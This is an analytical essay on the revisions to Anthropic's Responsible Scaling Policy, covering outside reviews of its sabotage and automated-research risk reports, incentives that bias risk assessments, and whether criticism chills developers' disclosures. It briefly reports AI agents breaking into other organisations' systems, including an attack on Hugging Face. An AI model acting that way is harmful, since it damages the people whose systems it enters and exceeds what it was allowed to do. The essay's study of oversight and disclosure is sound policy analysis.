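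In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund traced how an exception to this promise widened. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 of the policy, published in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The wider exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

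In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the danger from these lapses to be minimal, and it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic was probably taking its rules seriously, since it reported a delay of only three days.

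A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard that month, and it also narrowed the standard so that security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few disloyal employees would add little to it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just when it would have had to meet the stricter version. The executive summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

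### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever other developers do, but writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

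Anthropic's plans for itself differ most from its recommendations for all developers when it comes to models that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the developer's chief executive. Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' alignment and better in-house attacks on its safeguards. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could carry them all out and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

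| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause, unless a rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Pause only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
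| Main duty at that threshold | Show how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level | Pursue its published safety goals and report on them |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at ASL-4, which Anthropic never clearly defined | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Overall public risk assessment | None on a fixed schedule | Every three to six months |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its starting position. It used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to similar conduct if developers knew everything about one another, but they know rather little about one another's safeguards, so the starting position will often determine what Anthropic does.

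Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow cases, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. First, if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and it cannot yet match them. In the earlier example of two developers, this is a promise to be careful if the rival is careful. One secretive company could stop the second promise from ever applying, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. Karnofsky describes these provisions as a signal of intentions and expects little good or harm from them.

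Much of the new policy consists of publishing documents. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals rather than commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. By April 2026 it had met two goals by launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders cannot judge the report, and launching a project is much easier than getting results from it. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

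The Risk Reports are more demanding. They must cover every public model, and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and discuss any goals it has missed. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board.

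Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model reaches the threshold for automated research and the public report omits so much that an expert reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether the omissions go that far. The rules for the review itself are fairly strict. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, must see a nearly complete report, and can publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them.

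Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In late April it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers, which is a real improvement. Some changes weakened the policy. Version 3.0 had promised the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic to share it with at least 200 employees. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises do not cover.

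Williams and Freund noticed that the rewrite had dropped the old policy's references to cyber operations without explanation, although cyber operations had never been a full risk category. Version 3.4 still had no threshold for cyberattacks. The omission looks worse now than it did in February, because developers' own models broke into other organisations' systems this year.

### What the old policy did inside the company

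Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he never saw a voluntary pause as one of the policies' main goals. He wanted them to test rules that governments might later adopt, spread agreement about the risks, and push companies to build safeguards.

He is most positive about the policy's effect on jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons much better than they would have without something like the policy. The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Researchers had to invent the classifiers, engineers had to build them into products and keep them cheap to run,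 and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Someone also had to decide who deserved an exemption, and to make sure that partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same checks. Any of these teams could have treated the work as somebody else's priority. The policy gave them a common goal, and a Responsible Scaling Officer to settle disputes about it.

This is plausible, and Karnofsky is more believable for admitting that he does not know whether the work was worth the effort. But nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) noted that some other companies had since built similar classifiers. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have had their own reasons, in which case Anthropic might eventually have built its classifiers without the policy.

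Public reporting also seems to have put some pressure on staff to keep safeguards in place, though it didn't forbid them from weakening any. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report on why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky says that staff who later wanted to weaken a safeguard often heard the objection that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

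Karnofsky is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which he thinks was good, and to concentrate on protecting model weights. The company limited how much data could leave its systems, because stealing the weights means copying a very large file. He considers this a decent bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access. He believes stopping them was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier standard even without its new data limits.

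Karnofsky worried most about the levels above ASL-3. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and people inside the company generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves. RAND has judged the top grade on its security scale currently impossible to reach, and likely to require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to meet such requirements in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He says the urgency staff had felt when working on ASL-3 disappeared. They could attempt projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline would not arrive.

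He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In 2023, Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could show to governments and rivals. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Karnofsky expected a company that paused on evidence like this to look as if it were raising a false alarm.

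### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concluded from this experience that a public target should meet three conditions. It should be ambitious enough to make people do more than they otherwise would. It should be achievable, because people have no reason to start on an impossible target. And it should be robustly beneficial, meaning that the company would be glad to have pursued it even if the future turned out differently than expected.

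His own examples show how hard it is to meet all of these conditions. Resistance to jailbreaks was an ambitious goal that proved achievable, but he wonders whether moderate resistance on many subjects would have been better than strong resistance on a few. ASL-3 security was achievable or ambitious, depending on how staff read it. The goals for the highest levels were far from achievable.

The test is good for choosing the next year's work but much worse for deciding whether a model is safe to build. Whether a company can put a safeguard in place depends on how much time it allows, and Karnofsky mostly takes the pace of development as given. A safeguard that would take three years then fails the test even if the model is too dangerous without it, which is the kind of case people wanted a promise to pause for.

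Karnofsky would probably answer that version 3.0 still states what safety requires, in its industry-wide recommendations. He also never claimed that such policies could keep the risk low by themselves. That is a fair defence of the document, but Anthropic still has no general promise about what it will do when an achievable target isn't enough for safety.

### The price of an honest assessment

Karnofsky also felt that the old policy put distorting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments of its own models, because finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have had drastic consequences.

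An example with invented numbers shows how strong such pressure might be. Suppose that a developer loses 100 if it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, because it must delay the model until better safeguards are ready. If it understates the model's abilities, it loses 150 if someone exposes it and nothing otherwise. With a 0.2 chance of exposure, it loses 30 on average (0.2 × 150). The developer is 70 better off on average if it understates, so a promise meant to make it careful gives it a reason to bias its assessment.

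This can happen without anyone lying. When the evidence is ambiguous, staff must decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what counts as a pass, and each choice can be slightly biased towards the answer that costs the company less. Ambiguity also makes exposure unlikely, because critics cannot prove that the answer was wrong.

A developer in this example would declare honestly if the chance of exposure were above two-thirds (100 ÷ 150). It would also do so if declaring became much less burdensome, which is the approach Anthropic took in version 3.0. The table compares the possibilities for a model that has crossed the threshold, and assumes the developer loses only 10 by declaring when no delay follows.

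| Policy | Chance of exposure | Cost of declaring | Expected cost of understating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause, little outside scrutiny | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | Developer understates: no warning, no delay |
| Risk report without a promise to pause | 0.2 | 10 | 30 | Developer declares: warning, no delay |
| Promise to pause, strong outside review | 0.7 | 100 | 105 | Developer declares: warning and delay |

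The change is an improvement over a promise that nobody can check. But if outsiders can check the promise, the change gives up the delay without gaining anything in return. Anthropic could have kept its thresholds and let an independent body decide when a model had crossed them. Karnofsky would reply that the delay itself is a mistake when rivals do not pause. That may be true, but it is an argument about rivals, and the pressure on risk assessments does little to support it.

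From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under a rule like that, a reviewer can raise the chance of exposure by finding a serious flaw in the company's argument, which is far easier than proving that the model is dangerous.

There is some evidence that the pressure was real. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. This fits both Karnofsky's account, that the rule was distorting assessments, and a more suspicious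 one, that Anthropic removed a threshold it was about to reach. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which must have covered some of the same ground.

Anthropic has also changed the replacement threshold. In April, it explained that compressing two years of progress into one meant doubling the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. This makes a large difference. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In July, the company added that its models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It excluded cases where AI speeds up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much, leaving overall progress constant.

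Anthropic conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the revisions may well be honest attempts to define something new. But the threshold also determines when an outside review becomes compulsory, so Anthropic has an interest in where it is set. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses a different baseline, but it is close enough to the definition that two honest people might disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

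Thresholds can also set off an alarm as danger rises, a benefit that the example leaves out. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, liked the new emphasis on open reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### What outside reviewers have found

Anthropic had begun experimenting with outside reviews before the rewrite. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR (2026) received an unredacted text of the report on Opus 4.6 and reviewed two successive versions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

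The first Risk Report under version 3.0 did less well. METR criticized its section on automated research and also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the updated version, still concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the one of the original text, so the original's weaknesses would remain public even if Anthropic fixed them.

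This is good evidence that outside review can expose a poor argument. It does not show that the model was dangerous, because a reviewer can reject an argument without thinking that its conclusion is false. The new policy, version 3.0, does not require Anthropic to delay or restrict a model when a reviewer finds the company's case inadequate. In the example above, the chance of exposure has risen, but the penalty may have become very small.

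The review was also slow. METR published it on 8 May, 73 days after the Risk Report. In a compulsory review, Anthropic would ask for comments within 30 days, and even that is long for a report the company plans to replace within three to six months.

Anthropic's next Risk Report to attract much attention came out in August, roughly on schedule, and covered events up to 15 July. By then the trust could have demanded an outside review. Mowshowitz noted that it had not, and thought it should at least do so next time. An unused power may still make a company more careful, but the trust has less reason to hold back than a regulator, since a review would require little from Anthropic beyond staff time and some discomfort.

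The reports have disclosed some things that companies used to keep private. The AI researcher Charles Foster believed that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to explicitly describe the gap between its internal and public models. That disclosure is useful even if every reader disputes Anthropic's view of the risk, because rivals and governments cannot respond to a model they do not know about.

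### Did Anthropic break its word?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. If he remembers correctly, they were describing a promise that the company could not easily escape. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

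A written exchange from the time of the first version is another example. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence about pausing and accused the critic of not having read the document. He has since explained that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. His words allow that reading, but the critic wanted to know what Anthropic would do, and would not have guessed from the reply that the company might change the conditions first.

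Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks people have taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But he concedes that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were, which he considers poor judgement, including his own. He also accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. An employee has little to gain from saying this, so it is better evidence than critics' memories.

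It is less clear how many people acted on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit, and to make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas disputed the last claim because he had understood the policy as a way to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. Few people have named a decision they would have made differently. Ruben Bloom comes fairly close. He remembers employees reassuring him with the company's supposed policy of not pushing the frontier, and later with the Responsible Scaling Policy.

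Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the footnote in version 2 had made the promise conditional on what rivals did. It also changed the wording before the old version required a pause, so it is fairest to say that Anthropic amended its written promise rather than broke it. But some employees had also given assurances in conversation. Anyone who relied on those has good reason to feel that the company broke its word, and the company benefited from their trust without correcting them.

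Habryka and Mowshowitz both think that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy and that people should still hold it accountable for doing so. Accountability makes sense as an incentive, because a developer that can drop an unwise promise without consequences has little reason to think hard before making the next one. Mowshowitz also credits the company with announcing the change openly instead of waiting until a dangerous model was ready.

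Karnofsky worries about the opposite danger, that if people treat every loosening of a commitment as dishonourable, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and the next developer will promise less. He wants people to judge each change on its merits rather than presume that loosening is bad. But outsiders often cannot do this, because only the company has the relevant facts. It seems reasonable for them to be moderately suspicious of changes that suit the company until it discloses more.

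Habryka also objected that a promise was never firm if the company could keep experimenting with different ones. Karnofsky answered that revising the policy had been hard, since he had begun pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year. That is a much greater burden than the few days of bad coverage in the earlier example about amending a promise, but it fell on staff, and outsiders could not see it. According to Thomas, many employees could follow discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Yet in May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which described a public commitment not to train or deploy. Anthropic did not need to announce every internal debate, but it could have moved the footnote about rivals into the main text.

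Habryka and Mowshowitz now want Anthropic to say what it "intends" and stop using the word "commitment". This goes a little too far, because the word fits the timetable for Risk Reports. Anthropic can abandon that timetable whenever its board agrees, but until then outsiders can see whether a report has appeared, and a missed one would be a breach. The word fits the Roadmap much less well, but Anthropic has not used it there.

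### Will other developers follow?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would treat the change as permission to weaken their own without adding any Risk Reports. So far there is no clear case of this. Google DeepMind had no comparable promise to drop, and OpenAI still had a promise to halt when it placed Astra at its highest danger level in September. The effect might be hard to see, because a company could avoid making a promise in the first place instead of withdrawing one publicly.

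Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to favour it on balance. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last. But they also suggested promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted these together with the Risk Reports without giving up much, and Karnofsky's account seems to offer no good argument against them.

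The case for dropping the promise depends heavily on a judgement about what competitors would do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky believed that some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity. A commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that Anthropic was treating political will as outside its control, when its own chief executive had often played down the idea of a pause and could have used his influence to argue for one.

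Seven months later Amodei did call for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day that this was necessary. Karnofsky could take this as support, because he had argued that a call for a truce is more credible from a company near the front of the race. So could McInnis, because one essay from Amodei had changed what rivals were willing to say in public. But the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during those seven months, probably did more to change people's minds than Anthropic's position in the race or Amodei's essay.

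Mowshowitz predicted in April that Anthropic would always find a reason to continue. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. The closest Anthropic has come to such a pause is the six-week delay it announced in November.

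## Does criticism make developers publish less?

After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Zvi Mowshowitz devoted the first of his two posts on the new policy to whether the company had broken its word. Such a post would be harder to write about Google DeepMind. Both companies signed the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, but Google DeepMind's current framework contains no promise to pause as firm as the one Anthropic dropped. A developer deciding what to publish next might conclude that Google DeepMind was wiser to avoid such a firm promise.

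The worry is that criticism has a chilling effect, meaning that developers make fewer or less clear public statements because of the penalties those statements attract. Suppose two developers release similar models without a safeguard that both could have built, and only one of them had promised it. Both deserve blame for the missing safeguard. If people blame the developer that made the promise more, the extra blame is a penalty for having promised. A company that expects this penalty often enough will do better by saying nothing. A chilling effect therefore requires critics to blame the promise-breaker more and developers to respond by promising less, and the first could easily happen without the second.

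When someone proposed a watchdog that would keep a "wall of shame" for companies that backpedal on safety, Stein-Perlman replied that it would discourage companies from making nontrivial, falsifiable commitments. He added that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that never makes any. He thought a careful watchdog could still do the job well, but he worried less about broken commitments than about policies so weak that a company could follow them and still be unsafe.

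### When silence becomes the safer choice

An example with invented numbers shows when blame would have this effect. Suppose a developer gains 10 units of goodwill from employees, customers and officials by publishing a promise. With probability q it falls short, and then it loses f units to the extra blame. Publishing is worth 10 − qf on average and silence is worth 0, so the developer publishes as long as f is below 10 ÷ q. A careful developer that falls short 30% of the time publishes if f is below 33.3, while a careless one that falls short 80% of the time publishes only if f is below 12.5.

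| Extra blame for falling short (f) | Careful developer (q = 0.3) | Careless developer (q = 0.8) | What a promise tells readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Publishes, and gains 8.5 | Publishes, and gains 6 | Nothing, because both make it |
| 20 | Publishes, and gains 4 | Stays silent, because publishing would lose it 6 | The developer is careful |
| 40 | Stays silent, because publishing would lose it 2 | Stays silent, because publishing would lose it 22 | Nobody makes one |

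When f rises from 5 to 20, the number of promises halves, but readers are better off because the careless developer no longer makes a promise it would probably have broken. Once f passes 33.3, the careful developer stops making promises too, which is a loss for readers.

Critics can also penalise silence. In the discussion with Stein-Perlman, someone suggested a table of things that companies ought to do, with the worst score for companies that had not even promised to do them. Suppose that a silent developer loses 10 from a low score. The careful developer now publishes if f is below 66.7, and the careless one if f is below 25. The careful developer will therefore publish under harsher criticism than before, but some empty promises also return. At f = 20, the careless developer loses 6 on average by publishing and 10 by staying silent, so it publishes, and readers can no longer tell the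 two apart. Critics who penalise silence therefore have to penalise broken promises more heavily as well.

Critics can also discourage developers from making promises without blaming anyone, by treating the promises as worthless. A reader of the newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, made this complaint about an article that called voluntary commitments insufficient. The reader agreed with the main point, but thought it was hard to make such policies attractive to companies if critics responded to each one by saying it "didn't mean anything anyway". In the example, if the credit fell from 10 to 4, the careful developer's limit would fall from 33.3 to 13.3. That developer would then stay silent at f = 20, even though critics were no harsher about broken promises than before.

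The example also assumes that a developer has only one promise to make. But a developer can choose how bold to be, and bolder promises are harder to keep. If the careful developer earned the same credit for a promise it would break half the time, its limit would fall from 33.3 to 20. Bolder promises usually earn more credit, so a better comparison gives the careful developer three promises to choose from. The last three columns show what each promise is worth to it on average.

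| Promise | Credit | Chance of falling short | f = 10 | f = 20 | f = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We aim to involve outside testers | 4 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Outside testers will have two weeks with every model before release | 10 | 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| They will have six weeks, and we will publish their report unedited | 15 | 0.6 | 9 | 3 | −3 |

The developer promises six weeks when f is 10 and two weeks when f is 20. When f is 30, it states only an aim, which it would keep publishing until f reached 80. If real developers behave at all like this, a chilling effect will weaken their wording long before it stops anyone from publishing, and counting published documents will not detect it.

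### Why people blame hypocrites

The extra blame for broken promises is a little strange. Few people object to an executive who flies often, or to one who urges everyone to fly less, but many object to an executive who does both. They would think better of her if she had said nothing about flying, although her flights would have done the same harm.

Some philosophers explain people's dislike of hypocrites as a defence against false signals. Suppose a customer gains 1 from hiring a careful developer, 0 from hiring a careless one and 0.6 from hiring neither. Four in ten developers are careful. If developers lose nothing by making false claims, they will all claim to be careful, so the customer expects 0.4 from hiring one and hires no one. The careful developers lose a contract that the customer would have given them if it could have identified them. If a careless developer would lose more from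 a false claim than it would gain from the contract, only careful developers will make the claim, and the customer will hire one of them. Honest companies therefore have good reason to want people to dislike hypocrites.

In this version of the argument, blame can never be too harsh, because honest developers never incur it. But the careful developer in the earlier example still fell short 30% of the time, so harsh blame could stop it from publishing commitments. Much of the disagreement about how hard critics should be on developers is about how often careful developers fall short. A company may miss a deadline because it never meant to meet it, or because a laboratory study took twice as long as expected. Harsh blame mostly deters dishonest commitments if innocent failures are rare, but mostly deters ambitious ones if such failures are common.

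Experiments support the idea that people dislike hypocrites for misleading them. The psychologist Jillian Jordan and three colleagues reported in 2017 that participants judged people more harshly for condemning a misdeed they had committed themselves than for directly lying about their own conduct. Participants did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to the misdeed, even though their conduct still contradicted their stated values, but admitting to an unrelated misdeed did not improve participants' opinion of them.

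If people judge companies in the same way, a developer could reduce the blame for a broken promise by reporting its own failure. Anthropic did something like this in October 2024 when it announced that its tests had finished three days late, and there is little sign that this harmed the company. But the experiments were about individuals, and readers may be more suspicious of a confession if a communications department has approved it.

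Critics of AI companies often accuse them more broadly of hypocrisy for warning that AI could kill everyone and building it anyway. Critch (2024), in *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, thinks these critics often ignore important differences between companies. One developer might say that nobody should be allowed to build human-level AI without regulation, while openly building it and using its money and influence to get that regulation. Critch calls this reformative hypocrisy and considers it sometimes better than abstaining, because the developer uses some of the proceeds of a dangerous activity to reduce the danger. Another developer might say the same thing but call regulation hopeless and make no effort to support it. This is also honest, but it erodes the norm the developer claims to believe in. The worst cases are dishonest, such as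 a company that calls for regulation in public and quietly undermines it, or one that secretly builds what it says should not be allowed.

Critch wants critics to reward honesty that supports reform and to watch closely for imitations of it, since a dishonest company can pass for a reformer for a long time. This advice is sensible but hard for outsiders to follow, because they would need to know what a company's lobbyists say in private. One reply to Critch's essay objected to the label "hypocrite", because people who campaign for higher taxes without donating extra money to the government are not hypocrites. That objection seems right, and it suggests that Critch's argument is limited in scope, because a company that keeps building AI while it campaigns for rules has not necessarily promised to stop. A broken promise misleads people who relied on it, and Critch does not ask them to overlook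 that.

Others in the AI safety community think that developers already get too little criticism. They argue that people presume good faith because they know and like many of the companies' employees, and that this is a mistake when the stakes are so high and those employees are under such strong pressure. A company can gain trust by publishing essays, reports and loosely worded petitions that require little of it. If its leaders expected that being caught would ruin their reputation, they would have less reason to try anything devious. On this view, people should not be friendly to a company until it does something harder to fake, such as letting outside evaluators publish without its approval.

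Even on this argument, pressure may make companies less open if it falls mainly on the more open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic tell the public more than most of their rivals do, which gives critics more to criticise. Being harsher with everyone would raise f, but if critics also penalised companies that say little, the more open developers would have less reason to withhold information.

### What companies did when activists attacked greenwashing

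Companies have faced the same choice over their environmental records for decades. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) noticed in *Greenwash* that activists reacted more angrily to companies that claimed to be virtuous than to those that never did. BP often advertised its efforts against global warming, and activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave it a mock award for the best greenwash. Exxon, for years one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less of their attention.

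Lyon and Maxwell modeled how firms respond to the threat of criticism. A firm has two activities, each of which turns out well for the environment with probability r. The manager has probability θ of learning how each activity turned out. He can disclose or withhold what he learns, but he cannot lie. If he reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If he has hidden a failure, the activist exposes the firm with probability α and imposes a penalty of P. Investors value the firm by what the manager discloses and by what they infer from his silence.

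Only a manager who knows of one success and one failure has a difficult decision. He can report both, report only the success (greenwashing), or report nothing, which the activist never punishes. His choice depends on η, the expected penalty (αP) divided by the difference in value between a success and a failure (u − d). He always greenwashes if η is zero and never does if it is 1 or more.

A manager who stops greenwashing may become more open or may, in Lyon and Maxwell's phrase, "clam up". Once η reaches 1, he reports everything if r is below 1 ÷ (2 − θ) and nothing if it is above. Suppose that r is 0.8, that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and that the manager has had one of each. If he reports both, investors value the firm at exactly 1. If θ is 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.67 and he stays silent, because investors value a silent firm at about 1.27, knowing that its manager may well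 have nothing to report. If θ is 0.9, the cut-off rises to about 0.91 and he reports both, because investors would assume that a silent manager was hiding something and would value the firm at only about 0.57.

The firms that go silent when activists press them are those that everyone expects to do well but that know rather little about their own performance. They gain little by announcing another success and lose a lot by admitting a failure. Firms with poor reputations and good information disclose more under such pressure. If the same is true of AI, harsh criticism is most likely to silence the developers that people trust most, but less so if everyone knows that those developers test their models thoroughly. Lyon and Maxwell think governments may have to encourage firms to adopt systems for measuring their environmental effects, because a manager with a good system can no longer claim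 ignorance of those effects.

However, the model covers facts that a firm already knows, not safety promises about what it will do later. The activist in the model punishes firms for selective reporting rather than for breaking promises. The result applies best to system cards and Risk Reports, where a developer knows its test results and decides which to publish.

There is direct evidence that some firms engage in greenhushing, which means keeping quiet about their environmental goals or work, often to avoid criticism. *Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) studied firms in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a well-known list of companies with good environmental and social records. It examined whether the firms mentioned their membership in sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory filings from 1999 to 2014. Carlos and Lewis wrote in the LSE Business Review that firms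 were less likely to mention it if they had recently had an embarrassment such as an oil spill or an environmental lawsuit. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices was a member for 14 years in a row and publicised this in its annual report, except in the two years when it was fighting a lawsuit over plans to build on environmentally sensitive land.

Yet the share of members that publicised their place in the index rose from 15% in 1999 to 78% in 2014. Carlos and Lewis think this happened because the index became better known. The threat of being called hypocrites led the most exposed firms to publicise their membership less, while most other firms publicised it more. Some firms may also have kept quiet for legal reasons, since lawyers for a company fighting an environmental lawsuit may prefer that it say nothing about the environment.

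An AI developer's silence could also do more harm than that of a firm that hides an environmental certificate. The firm still runs a cleaner factory, although Carlos and Lewis note that its rivals then feel less pressure to copy it. A developer that decides not to publish a safety commitment may never build the safeguard it would have promised.

Other studies found that scrutiny led companies to publish more. Lyon and Maxwell describe a study of the Exxon Valdez spill, which released 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon had little choice about discussing the spill in its annual report, but the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues. A later study of five major environmental incidents found the same pattern. Something similar happened in AI this year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside investigators publish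 what they found, and Amodei then wrote about similar incidents at Anthropic.

A company can publish more without becoming more candid. Between 1995 and 2003, some American electricity companies reported cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government scheme that let them report only on successful projects. Their total emissions rose, while those of companies outside the scheme fell. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes how some firms under pressure to report on the environment selectively disclose their more benign effects, and so appear more open than they are. If critics penalise AI developers for silence, developers may respond with more selective reports like these.

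### Are AI developers publishing less?

The best multi-year record of what AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They score each company out of 100 for what it makes public about its main model, from the training data to the model's effects on the economy. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025.

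The figures show a sharp rise and then an equally sharp fall, but part of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed many of the indicators in the latest edition and made several others harder to satisfy. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which finished in the bottom half.

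Companies also did less of the reporting themselves. In 2024, all 14 companies in the index submitted their own reports, often with new information. For the next edition only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the fall in scores therefore reflects some companies' unwillingness to report, which is itself a small reduction in openness.

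Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and did not do so in 2025. Six companies lost points between the two editions:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

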